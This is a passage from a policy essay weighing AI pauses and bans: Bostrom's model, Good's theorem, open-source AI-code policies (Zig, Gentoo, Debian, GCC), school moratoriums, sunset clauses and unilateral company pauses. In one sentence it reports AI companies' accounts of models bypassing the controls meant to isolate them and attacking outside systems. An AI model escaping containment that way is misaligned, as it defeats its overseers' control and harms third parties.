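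The model is less informative about whether a moratorium would end. Two states that pause still finish with a safe winner, so the model assumes that development resumes. But it suggests one way a moratorium could end. If safety research cut the risk of racing from 15 to 5 per cent, the threshold of 1.6 in the first row would rise to 2.9, and a state with a *C* of 2 would leave the moratorium. On this account, a moratorium based on self-interest would tend to end as AI became safer. The result is only suggestive, because the model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed it gains.

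But states might also want a permanent pause. In the first row, a mutual pause is worth ½ to each state because it gives each an even chance of winning everything. A government that valued the present balance of power at more than ½ would prefer that the pause never end, even after AI had become safe. Roussel and colleagues do not include this possibility, though it seems realistic for a power that expects to fall behind.

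### What evidence would narrow the disagreement

In Bostrom's model, the length of a justified pause depends most on the speed of safety research. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, a yearly safety improvement of 1 per cent supports no pause, while 10 per cent supports a nine-year pause. Researchers can't measure the risk of extinction directly, but they can check whether they get better each year at finding and correcting dangerous behaviour in a fixed set of models. If a year of concentrated work on the most capable existing models produced little progress, the case for a short pause would weaken, and people who think the risk is very high would have more reason to want a long one.

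Barnett's scepticism in 2023 rested partly on evidence that has since changed. He thought the arguments for an AI catastrophe were abstract and had little connection to the behaviour of real systems, and he cited GPT-4's good grasp of ordinary morality. By November 2026, Ralston could cite reports from several leading AI companies that models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had attacked outside systems. Such incidents raise the probability that a pause is needed, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would end, and they might make governments slower to end it.

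People's reasons for supporting a pause help indicate whether it could be lifted again. Roussel and colleagues report polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Taken at face value, these respondents support a pause that would end once that condition was met. Pollsters could ask them what evidence of safety would satisfy them, and whether they would still object because of jobs or a dislike of the technology. If no evidence would satisfy most of them, Barnett's fear that a pause would be extended indefinitely would look well founded.

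Governments could also test the procedures for verifying and lifting a pause before they need them. The United States and China could try to verify a halt to large training runs for a few months, then try to jointly approve one modest system without exposing its design. If inspectors missed a secret project planted as a test, decades-long pauses would look even less feasible than Carlsmith thinks. If the halt held but the two countries could not agree to approve the system, the danger that nobody could lift a pause would deserve more weight than Grace gives it.

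## How a stance changes what can be learned about AI quality

The support-desk firm learned how good AI was by waiting a year, and it would have learned this whatever stance it took. The software project's maintainers may not find out, because they would learn most about AI-written code by reviewing it, which a ban prevents. A stance can therefore cut off the evidence that would show whether it was right, and the wager table omits that loss.

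### What free evidence is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Let *e* stand for a possible result of an inquiry and *a* for an act. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result:

value of looking first = Σₑ P(*e*) × maxₐ E[*u*(*a*) | *e*]

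Someone who does not look has to pick one act for all the results:

value of not looking = maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) × E[*u*(*a*) | *e*]

For any given result, the best act for that result does at least as well as an act fixed in advance. The expected value of choosing after seeing the result is therefore at least as high as that of choosing beforehand, and it is higher if some possible result would change the choice.

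Suppose the maintainers think there is a 30 per cent chance that AI-written code is poor. Each year, they lose 1 if they refuse good code and 9 if they accept poor code, as in the table. They refuse, at an expected loss of 0.7 a year. Another project then offers them the results of its own trial for free. Such a trial comes out clean 90 per cent of the time if the code is good and 10 per cent of the time if it is poor.

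| Result of the trial | Probability | Chance of poor code given the result | Best act | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 66% | 5% | Accept | 0.27 |
| **Not clean** | 34% | 79% | Refuse | 0.07 |

The trial reduces the expected loss from 0.7 to 0.34 a year, so its evidence is worth 0.36 a year. Weaker evidence may be worth nothing. If good code passed the trial only 70 per cent of the time and poor code passed 30 per cent of the time, a clean result would still leave a 16 per cent chance of poor code. That is above the break-even probability of 10 per cent, so the maintainers would refuse whatever the result. The more unequal the losses, the stronger the evidence must be to overturn the cautious choice.

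If nobody offers them a trial, the maintainers could get the same information by accepting AI-written code for a year. That has an expected loss of 2.7, which is 2 more than another year of refusing. But if the quality of the code stays the same, the knowledge saves 0.36 in every later year, and after six years it has paid for itself. The one-year table, in which accepting looks almost four times as bad as refusing, gives no hint of this. (A small pilot would probably teach them much of the same for less.)

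Good's theorem assumes that getting the evidence takes no time or effort, but reviewing patches takes time that maintainers are short of. It also assumes that they draw the right conclusions from the evidence and that they maximise expected utility, which not everyone who makes a wager argument does. The philosopher Lara Buchak has shown that someone who gives worse outcomes extra weight can have reason to turn down evidence even when getting it takes no effort, because it might mislead her into the riskier act. A maintainer who supports the ban to avoid risk may therefore be consistent in not wanting to look at the evidence.

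### Why a bad start goes uncorrected

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Jerker Denrell and James March, 2001) describes simulated learners who repeat what has gone well and drop what has gone badly. These learners became biased against risky options, and against new ones that improve with practice. Denrell and March called this the *hot-stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. People who overestimate an option keep using it and discover their mistake, but those who underestimate it stop using it, so they never get the results that would correct them.

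Suppose a hundred projects try AI-written code, and each month it brings each project either a gain of 5 units or a loss of 3, with equal probability, for an average gain of 1. If every project that has a bad first month bans the code, about half will ban it, having seen only a loss of 3. The rest will continue and find that the average is close to 1. A survey of all hundred projects would then give an average of about −1, so the code would appear harmful even though it helps on average and every project reported its experience honestly.

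Because some contributors ignore bans, a ban on AI-written code may leave maintainers with biased evidence of its quality, which is worse than having none. They see such code mainly from people who break rules, and they recognise it mainly when it is bad. If a careful contributor uses AI well and doesn't mention it, maintainers will assume the contributor is a good programmer. After two years, they could have identified many terrible AI submissions and still have little idea how good the tools are.

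### Acting on a stance until one believes it

Pascal advised the unbeliever to act as a believer until belief followed, and a public stance might affect its supporters in the same way. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested something similar by having 39 laboratories ask people to write an essay, either against their own views or on a neutral subject. Those who argued against their own views ended up closer to the position they had defended. The usual theory predicted a stronger effect when the researchers stressed that people were free to refuse, but the study didn't find one. Defending a position can therefore shift opinions, at least shortly afterwards, but the experiment didn't test the effect of enforcing a policy for several years.

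In July 2026 the developers of GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, debated whether to ban AI-written contributions. One participant made the wager argument almost in full. He said the project could remove a ban if AI's supporters turned out to be right, and would lose no opportunity by waiting. He also thought AI tools crowd out other ways of working, which would make adoption harder to undo than a ban.

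The claim that waiting would lose no opportunity soon met a counterexample. In an exchange quoted by Josh (2026), Moritz Angermann, a developer who wanted GHC to permit AI tools, said that a ban would make him stop caring about the project, though he still preferred a ban to a policy that tolerated AI users as second-class contributors. If people like him leave, a project loses both their work and the members most likely to notice that AI has improved. Its collective opinion of AI would fall even if no one changed their mind, an effect that Pascal did not have to consider because his wager involved only one bettor.

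The same debate shows that taking a public stance need not stop people from changing their minds. Julian Ospald had announced that a blanket ban was the only policy he would support. Eleven days later, after two days of video calls, he and Moritz Angermann published a joint proposal, *A shared statement on our environment in the face of LLMs*. They would allow contributions from large language models (LLMs) if contributors label them clearly, and they expect the project's values to evolve with experience and scientific evidence. A long conversation with an opponent seems to have moved Ospald, since no important new facts about AI quality had come out in the meantime. But he had held his position for only days, and GHC had not yet built any rules or habits around it.

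### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

The GHC participant who wanted to wait and see was relying on *learning by waiting*, which means finding out about a technology over time without using it more. *Learning by doing* means finding out by using it more. A project that waits can expect courts to settle some copyright questions, and it can watch what happens in other projects. Bonzini's case for relaxing QEMU's ban, for example, relied partly on the legal experience of projects that had accepted AI-assisted work.

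However, a project that waits before using AI depends on projects that didn't wait for much of what it learns. If every project waited, none would find out how AI-written code holds up in a large program. Some questions can also only be answered within a particular project. GHC's developers could read about AI in other compilers for years without learning whether their own reviewers would spot its mistakes. The essay *GenAI* (2026), by a former debate coach who personally avoids AI, presents as one side's case the stronger claim that people find the remedies for AI's faults by working with models and would not find them under a ban.

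Economists reach opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt a new technology depending on how they assume society learns about its dangers. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that the pace of learning does not depend on how much anyone uses the technology. Slow adoption then loses some benefits but no information, and they find that gradual adoption is best. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Joshua Gans assumes that people discover harms only where they have adopted the technology. Slow adoption then also slows discovery, and he finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

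In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles also have regulators learn by doing, but they look at who bears the harm from mistakes. They find that requiring approval or testing is not enough, because developers don't bear all the harm they cause. When testing is cheap, combining mandatory tests with liability for damage comes close to the best result for society.

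A wager argument for delay therefore assumes, beyond its four premises, that the important evidence will come with time and not only from use. Two people who agree about the stakes, the probabilities and the ease of reversing course can still disagree about a pause because they disagree about how that evidence will come.

### A speed limit on a technology nobody understands yet

People learn in both ways, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both in one model. A technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. Each period, a firm chooses how far to scale it up, and a regulator can tax the firm or forbid certain levels of scale. The regulator and the firm both receive information as the scale grows and as time passes, but the firm may learn more. Scaling is irreversible, so the firm can stop but can't scale back down.

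The firm is also more willing to expand than society would like. Suppose each unit of scale brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 3 if it is harmful, while the firm gets the whole gain but bears only a third of the loss. Ignoring what either might learn later, society breaks even when the probability of harm is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent, and the firm breaks even at 50 per cent. If both put the probability at 40 per cent, the firm wants to expand even though society wants it to stop.

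Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows. The firm may choose any scale up to the cap without being taxed. The cap rises over time if the news is good and stops rising if the news is bad.

Their first theorem states that no policy in the model gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, across everything the firm might learn and every degree of excess keenness. In one possible case, the firm knows no more than the regulator. Society then can't do better than if the regulator ran the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. With the speed limit, society gets at least that much in every other case too. If the firm goes up to the cap, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If it stays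 below, it has learned something discouraging or wants to wait for news that might be. In the example, a firm that holds back must think that harm is more likely than not, and society would have wanted to stop well before that.

The second theorem shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace partway through. A policy that also paid the firm to grow as far as the cap might give the same guarantee at the outset. But the regulator would later do better by dropping the payments, because the firm would then stop sooner after bad news.

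These results depend on strong assumptions. The regulator must be able to observe the scale of the technology and enforce the cap, and the model includes no rival firms or countries. The firm must know at least as much as the regulator, which seems realistic for AI. It must also never be more cautious than society, which is harder to assume of every AI company, since some might hold back for fear of lawsuits.

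The theorems do not remove the need for probabilities either, because their worst case covers only what the firm knows and wants. To set the cap, the regulator still needs its own estimate of how dangerous the technology is and how much each further step would teach. If it thinks harm is likely enough, the cap could stay at zero, which would be a ban. The model is therefore compatible with a pause, rapid growth and most policies in between. It adds to the wager argument a reason to let the cap depend on what people find out, and to leave the firm free to act on bad news before the regulator hears of it.

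An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), covers only learning by doing. In that setting, the best policy is to charge the firm a fixed fee and then let it develop freely up to a hard limit. The limit protects society against what they call weak optimism. When harms are rare and extreme, each month without a disaster makes the firm slightly more confident, and under a simple tax it might carry on indefinitely, even after a regulator with the same information would have stopped. The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence of safety, but people can easily give it too much weight.

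Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature, because more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and scaling them has taught people a great deal. What people learned from scaling is a fair example of learning by doing. But the absence of harm does not show that the letter was wrong, because taking a risk can be a bad decision even when it turns out well. If the chance of serious harm between 2023 and 2026 had been 10 per cent, the most likely result would still have been no serious harm.

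### What software projects can learn under their own rules

Open-source projects have adopted nearly every kind of AI policy. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) sorted the rules of 67 prominent projects and communities, as they stood in February 2026, by their main approach. These approaches differ in what they let maintainers learn about AI quality.

| Main approach | Projects | What maintainers can learn from their own reviews |
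|---|---|---|
| **Prohibit AI contributions** | 14 | How people who ignore the ban use AI |
| **Set special conditions for AI** | 40 | How AI contributions fare, if contributors label them |
| **Apply ordinary quality rules** | 13 | Whether contributions are good, but not which ones AI wrote |

Yang and colleagues looked for projects with explicit rules and followed links from one to the next, so their figures do not measure how common each approach is. They also did not test whether the rules work.

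Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, started instead from 1,000 of the most popular active repositories on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and found AI policies in 118. Of these, 92 allowed AI help and 26 discouraged it. By their count, 60 required contributors to disclose AI use, which is 6 per cent of the whole sample. Many of the disclosure rules are vague and apply only to a "significant" or "meaningful" use of AI, so even these projects will label only some of their AI-written code. Contributors who disclose are also likely to be more conscientious than those who don't, which would make labelled AI code look better than AI code in general.

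The developers of the programming language Zig forbid using LLMs for code, bug reports and comments, and even for translating comments into English. Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind the language, explains the ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). He compares reviewing a newcomer's work to betting on the person. Helping someone fix a first patch often takes longer than writing it oneself, and is worthwhile for the project only if that person becomes a trusted, regular contributor. He considers it irrational to bet on LLM users while plenty of other people want to contribute.

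As Willison (2026) points out, Cro's argument implies that even a perfect AI-written patch would not justify the time spent reviewing it, because it does nothing to train a future contributor. Better models would therefore not refute the argument, but evidence that people who start out with AI often become skilled maintainers would. Zig's ban prevents its own team from collecting that evidence. Still, Cro's argument answers Good's theorem quite well, because the theorem applies only to free evidence. Reviewers' hours are limited, so gathering evidence about LLM users means leaving a promising newcomer's patch unread.

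Cro also reports that most of the AI submissions Zig received were bad, ranging from code that would not compile to first contributions of 10,000 lines. He calls this a misuse of the tools and does not claim that the tools are incapable of better work. The policy risks the hot-stove effect, although Cro says the team plans to adjust it as they learn more.

Zig can still get some evidence about AI quality from outside the project. The team behind Bun, a program for running JavaScript that was then written in Zig, kept its own modified copy of the language and used AI heavily. The team made Bun compile four times faster, and cited Zig's ban as its reason for not offering the change back. The ban may not have lost Zig the patch, because by Willison's account a core Zig developer said the project would have declined it anyway over its implications for the language's design. Zig's developers could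 still study the modified copy and learn from it without accepting any of its code.

**Gentoo.** The Gentoo council banned contributions made with AI in April 2024 because of copyright, ethical and quality concerns. Anyone who wants the council to revisit the ban has to answer all three, and evidence about AI-written code bears only on quality. The ethical concerns include the energy and water that AI companies use and the harm their products do to employees, which good patches would not address. On quality, Gentoo acknowledged from the start that LLMs can help people who are careful enough, but objected that the project could not rely on such care. Answering that objection would require evidence of how contributors behave in practice, which is difficult to gather while the contributions are forbidden.

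The ban still leaves one source of evidence. It covers Gentoo's own work but not the outside software that Gentoo distributes, and some developers of that software use AI. Gentoo's maintainers can therefore compare bug reports about programs written with and without AI, if they know which are which.

According to *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026), the steering committee of GCC, a widely used set of compilers, has a July 2026 policy of declining AI-written contributions longer than about 15 lines. The policy still lets maintainers accept AI-written test cases, which they can remove if they prove bad. GCC's reviewers will therefore still see how well AI writes tests, where its mistakes are easy to undo, though they may learn little from this about how it would do on the compilers themselves.

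In August 2026, Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, offered its developers eight proposals on AI, from a ban to fairly open acceptance (*General Resolution*, 2026). The ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have been added to Debian's Social Contract, its founding statement of principles. Debian's published count (2026) shows that 144 voters ranked the ban above "none of the above" and 257 ranked it below. The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI and holds contributors to the usual standards.

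Debian's winning proposal beat another that would also have allowed AI-written work, by 203 votes to 148. The losing proposal called for contributors to disclose any substantial use of AI, while the winning one only encourages disclosure. Debian will therefore gain plenty of experience with AI-written code but may struggle to identify that code later. Both proposals allow Debian's position to evolve without another vote, and labels would have given its developers better grounds for deciding how to change it.

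### How quickly the evidence ages

Even good evidence about AI coding goes out of date. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Using a tool evidently does not automatically teach people whether it helps, since these developers had used AI for months and were still wrong about the direction of its effect.

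A maintainer could reasonably have cited that trial in favour of a ban in the summer of 2025. METR began a second trial that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. As METR (2026) reported the following February, tasks with AI now took the returning developers 18 per cent less time and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include no effect at all, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because of who and what had dropped out of the study. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One finished none of the tasks for which he or she was not allowed to use AI. (The lower pay, down from $150 an hour, probably put some people off too.)

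The maintainers worry more about hidden defects than about speed, and the evidence on quality is less encouraging. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study by Hao He and colleagues that Yang and colleagues cite, found that open-source projects worked faster for a time after adopting the coding tool Cursor. But their code also became more complex and triggered more warnings from automated checks, and both increases lasted. Defects are harder to spot in complex code. The study first appeared in November 2025, however, so it too describes older tools.

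So a bad result from early 2025 is a poor reason to keep a ban in late 2026, and the Gentoo council's judgement of AI quality is about a year older than that. But the speed of change also weakens the case for accepting AI-written code to learn about it. In the maintainers' example, accepting it for a year was worthwhile only if the knowledge stayed useful for about six years. If the knowledge is out of date after one year, the maintainers lose far more than they gain, and would do better to run a smaller trial or use other people's results.

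Other people's results may become harder to get, because adopting AI can destroy evidence, just as banning it can. To measure what AI adds, researchers need comparable people who work without it, and METR's developers were increasingly unwilling to do so. METR now considers that trial design unreliable. By May 2026 it was also using a survey, a method it calls flawed but useful, even though its first trial had shown how badly developers can misjudge their own speed. Projects that ban AI still have contributors who work without it. These projects differ from others in too many ways to serve as a proper control group, but if AI use becomes nearly universal elsewhere, researchers may have few other places to find such people.

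## Review dates, triggers and binding promises

The maintainers could try to make the reversibility premise true by including terms for ending their ban. Evidence about AI coding tools goes out of date within about a year, so they should decide at least that often whether to keep the ban. They could use any of four devices, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Device | If nobody acts | Who must act to end the ban | How it tends to fail |
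|---|---|---|---|
| **Expiry date** | The ban ends | Nobody | Supporters renew it out of habit |
| **Scheduled review** | The ban continues | The reviewers, then a majority of maintainers | The review slips, or nobody acts on it |
| **Measurable trigger** | The ban continues | Whoever certifies that AI-written code has met the test | The result is ambiguous, or people dispute what counts |
| **Staged limit** | The ban stays at its current stage | Whoever approves the next step | People settle at a comfortable stage |

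An expiry date means the ban's supporters have to act to keep it, where otherwise its opponents would have to act to repeal it. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress passed a security law, the USA PATRIOT Act, which it could have repealed at any time. But politicians in both parties knew that laws tend to stay in force through inertia, so they gave parts of it an end date.

The maintainers could gain a lot from an expiry date. If they can easily stop accepting AI-written code, an expiry date that cut the chance of a needless ban staying in place from 30 to 5 per cent would lower the break-even probability from 53 to 22 per cent. But this holds only if a ban with an end date usually ends.

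### What happens when laws expire

Gersen (2007) writes in *Temporary Legislation* that an overwhelming portion of the laws Congress enacts are temporary. Such laws expire automatically unless Congress reauthorises them, which it can do as often as it likes.

The Dickey-Wicker Amendment bars the US government from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos. It lapses at the end of each fiscal year, but Congress has attached it to the budget bills for health, labor and education every year since 1996, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*. Scientific American's *A 1996 Federal Budget Amendment Darkens the Future* explains that legislators renew it in a batch, without a separate vote. The renewal President Barack Obama signed in 2009 was one section of a 465-page spending bill, Catholic News Agency (2009) reported.

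A legislator who wanted the restriction to lapse would have had to contest one clause in a very large bill. John Eppig, a scientist at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, told The Scientist in 1996 that he did not think anyone would win votes by promising to remove the ban, because the possible medical benefits were hard to explain to the public. Many legislators may also have supported the restriction on its merits. It is impossible to tell how many from the batch renewals, because nobody had to vote on the restriction by itself.

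Officials and courts changed what the amendment meant in practice while its wording stayed the same. Congress adopted it before scientists had isolated human embryonic stem cells, so it was unclear whether it covered research on cells that someone else had taken from an embryo. A federal appeals court eventually allowed the government to fund this research. According to Drug Discovery News' *Embryonic stem cell research*, the court reasoned that Congress had renewed the amendment every year knowing that the government paid for such work. A routine renewal can therefore count as approval of whatever officials have been doing under the rule.

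Whether a temporary measure ends also depends on what would replace it. In the model in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal does not depend on the temporary policy itself, but on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent law underneath it. The same could happen in a vote among nine maintainers:

- Three like the ban best, then accepting labelled AI-written patches, then having no rules.
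- Four like labelled patches best, then the ban, then no rules.
- Two like no rules best, then labelled patches, then the ban.

Seven of the nine maintainers would vote to renew the ban if its expiry left the project with no rules. If the project would instead start accepting labelled patches automatically, six of the nine would let the ban expire. Their opinions of AI are the same in both cases, so they should decide what follows the ban when they adopt it.

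Researchers disagree about how useful expiry clauses are. Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker want Congress to give major laws end dates to force it to revisit them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization*. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that such dates tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, summarises a 2025 study that found benefits in American states, most consistently from clauses that put whole agencies up for renewal. The benefits varied a good deal between states and depended on a credible threat of expiry and on legislators actively choosing to renew. Without these, the dates became symbolic. Dickey-Wicker faces no credible threat of expiry, and legislators do not actively choose to renew it.

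*After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can affect people's behaviour even after it lapses, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. In *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013) propose using temporary law in this way, as a kind of nudge. For the maintainers, the same effect could be a problem, because contributors who left during a ban may stay away when it ends.

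### Measurable triggers and staged limits

An expiry date sets when people will decide about a rule, but not how they will decide. A trigger is a result, chosen in advance, that will lift or tighten the rule. Doctorow asked how someone who makes a wager would know he had lost, and a trigger answers that question.

Suppose 2 per cent of human-written patches contain a serious defect. The maintainers would call AI-written patches good if their rate were the same and poor if it were 6 per cent. They agree to lift the ban if AI-written patches pass a trial.

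| Trial | Chance that good code passes | Chance that poor code passes |
|---|---|---|
| **20 patches, no serious defects allowed** | 67% | 29% |
| **100 patches, up to 3 serious defects allowed** | 86% | 14% |

The short trial would keep out good code a third of the time and let in poor code almost as often. The longer trial is much more accurate, but it takes five times as much reviewing. Both would do worse if some defects stayed hidden until after the trial. A precise trigger can therefore still lead to the wrong decision, and the maintainers need to settle beforehand how many mistakes of each kind they can tolerate.

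People may also change what they do so that it falls outside the measure. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) address this problem for a limit on the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that would still slow progress if companies relabelled their work, and that experts could apply without much disagreement. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work towards the limit than miss work that speeds up AI.

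Their limit is meant for *pacing*, or adjusting the speed of AI development without stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause because he expects development to resume in a worse position after a pause. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a concrete version. A company would have to test each new model for at least 10 days before using it internally for anything else, and lawmakers might raise the wait in stages to 90 days as problems became harder to find. In an emergency, an outside auditor could release a model early, subject to later confirmation. Lawmakers would also need to say what evidence would shorten the wait, because otherwise it could stay at 90 days after better tests had made it unnecessary.

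### The school moratorium in Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026 Los Angeles school officials announced that they had blocked generative AI on district devices for an estimated 378,000 students. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the block as a one-year moratorium, so it has an end date. It also has something like a scheduled review, since Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that a committee the school board created in June will meet until April 2027 and recommend a policy for the board to approve. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, said she would not necessarily expect the pause to last forever.

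Officials have a year to write a longer-term policy, but the reported terms include no trigger, meaning no finding about learning or safety that would oblige them to lift or extend the moratorium. The blocking software can record students' screen time and app use to the second, but not whether they would have learned more with AI. Students can also still use AI for schoolwork on their own devices, which will make it hard to attribute any change in results to the moratorium. The announcement surprised even board members, so officials could perhaps extend the restriction as abruptly as they imposed it.

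Los Angeles schools banned ChatGPT in December 2022, but by August 2023 their superintendent was considering looser rules. New York City schools blocked it in January 2023, and by May their chancellor was ready to embrace it. But parents and teachers have since organised in favour of restrictions, and Mills Rodrigo expects they would almost certainly oppose lifting them. Some campaigners also want longer restrictions. Candidates for the Chicago school board are lining up to sign a pledge demanding a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

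New York City also adopted a one-year moratorium that September, which affects nearly 600,000 students (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The city plans AI pilots in some schools. Officials could learn more from these pilots than from a complete halt. The coalition that campaigned for the moratorium objects to the pilots and to the city's lack of metrics for evaluating AI tools. If the two sides agreed on metrics before the pilots began, they would have less room to argue about the results in 2027.

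### Promises that have to bind

All these devices are meant to make a stance easier to end, but some policies work only if they are hard to end. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. A threat or a promise influences other people only if they believe it, and they have more reason to believe someone who visibly cannot back out.

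Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found a similar problem in government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. People foresee that once there are houses on the plain, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build. The government makes the best choice at each moment and still ends up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind. Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if it is the best one when announced but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

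A promise to end a pause can be time-inconsistent too. A government might tell AI companies that a pause will last two years, so that they keep their research teams. When the two years are up, extending the pause by a few months may look like a precaution with little downside. Companies that foresee this will break up their teams at the start, and development will be harder to resume. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the adaptive speed limit avoids this problem because the regulator never has reason to replace it partway through.

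Making a promise binding has its own cost, which is that people can't correct it if it was a mistake. Suppose some volunteers will spend months learning to review the project's core code by hand, but only if they can trust the ban on AI-written code to last two years. Let *B* be the value of the work they would then do, *q* the chance that the maintainers will want to lift the ban early, and *h* the loss if they can't. A binding ban is better than one they can drop at any time when:

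*B* > *q* × *h*

If *B* is 3 and *h* is 4, the maintainers should bind themselves as long as *q* is below 75 per cent. Rapid progress in AI raises *q*, since it makes a change of mind more likely, and it may also raise *h*. The maintainers therefore have more reason to keep the freedom to revise, unless other people's reliance on the promise is very valuable.

As a middle course, the maintainers could keep the right to lift the ban but promise a year's notice, which might be enough for the volunteers. They could also promise to keep the ban until AI-written code passes the 100-patch trial and to lift it then, so the volunteers would know what condition they were relying on.

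### Conditional pauses

In 2023 some supporters of AI safety proposed a conditional pause. Developers would have to stop improving a system once standard tests showed that it had reached a set level of danger. For example, a test might measure whether a model could do 80 per cent of the tasks involved in copying itself without human help, with 80 per cent reliability. Developers could resume only after giving enough evidence that the danger would not arise.

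Committing to stop only if a trigger is reached has some advantages over stopping at once. Safety researchers would be able to study more powerful models, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI will be could still agree to stop if the danger appeared. Nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. One critic replied that political agreements take years to negotiate, so governments that waited for the trigger before starting talks would be too late.

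In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's revision of its safety policy, wrote that a moratorium might be worthwhile even with weak enforcement at first, because it would signal to other countries that the threat was serious. He was much less favourable to a pause by executive order that the next administration would probably overturn. He had very low confidence in these judgements, but they reveal a problem for the wager argument. Some of the intended benefits of a pause depend on other governments believing that it will last, and advertising how easily it can be dropped makes that harder to believe.

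### Should one company stop first?

In autumn 2026, writers on AI safety debated whether a single company should stop unilaterally. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander criticised the demand that companies "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" with no plan for what happens if others keep racing. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that unilateral stopping would damage the fallback, in which the companies most concerned about safety stay ahead. Mowshowitz disagrees and expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help even if no global pause follows.

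Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped research on making AI more capable. It defines the pause to suit its existing teams and moves staff to safety research and products instead of laying them off. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training.

Alexander is open to some pauses that are not global. In a later reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he ranked a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause arranged among the most safety-minded companies second. He and Irving therefore disagree more about whether one company should stop before it has an agreement than about whether a pause should have conditions.

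Irving doubts that an agreement to stop only if others do is easier to get than a commitment to stop first, even though it spares each company from taking a risk alone. Such an agreement commits a company to act later on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, which companies seldom do. Stopping first requires less interpretation at the start, though the company must still judge whether others have followed before it decides whether to resume.

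A company can limit what it risks by pausing for a fixed time. Suppose it loses 1 unit from a three-month pause if nobody follows and gains 4 if others do. It breaks even when the chance that others will follow is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. But rivals who know about the three-month limit may keep working until it runs out. A rival that fears the race has a reason to join only if it believes that the company will stay stopped if others stop and will resume if they don't. The company therefore needs to be free to end the pause, but rivals must believe that it will follow its rule for doing so.

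In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects to Alexander's fallback plan. Under that plan, careful companies would build very powerful AI as fast as they could, use their lead for safety work, and release the system at the last possible moment before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as racing for dominance. The difference lies in what the companies intend to do later, which outsiders cannot enforce.

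Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a promise that is even harder to check. In a passage quoted by Lifland, he called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He said he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." The promise depends on a change in the company's own beliefs, and he gave no test for that change.

### Anthropic's revised promise

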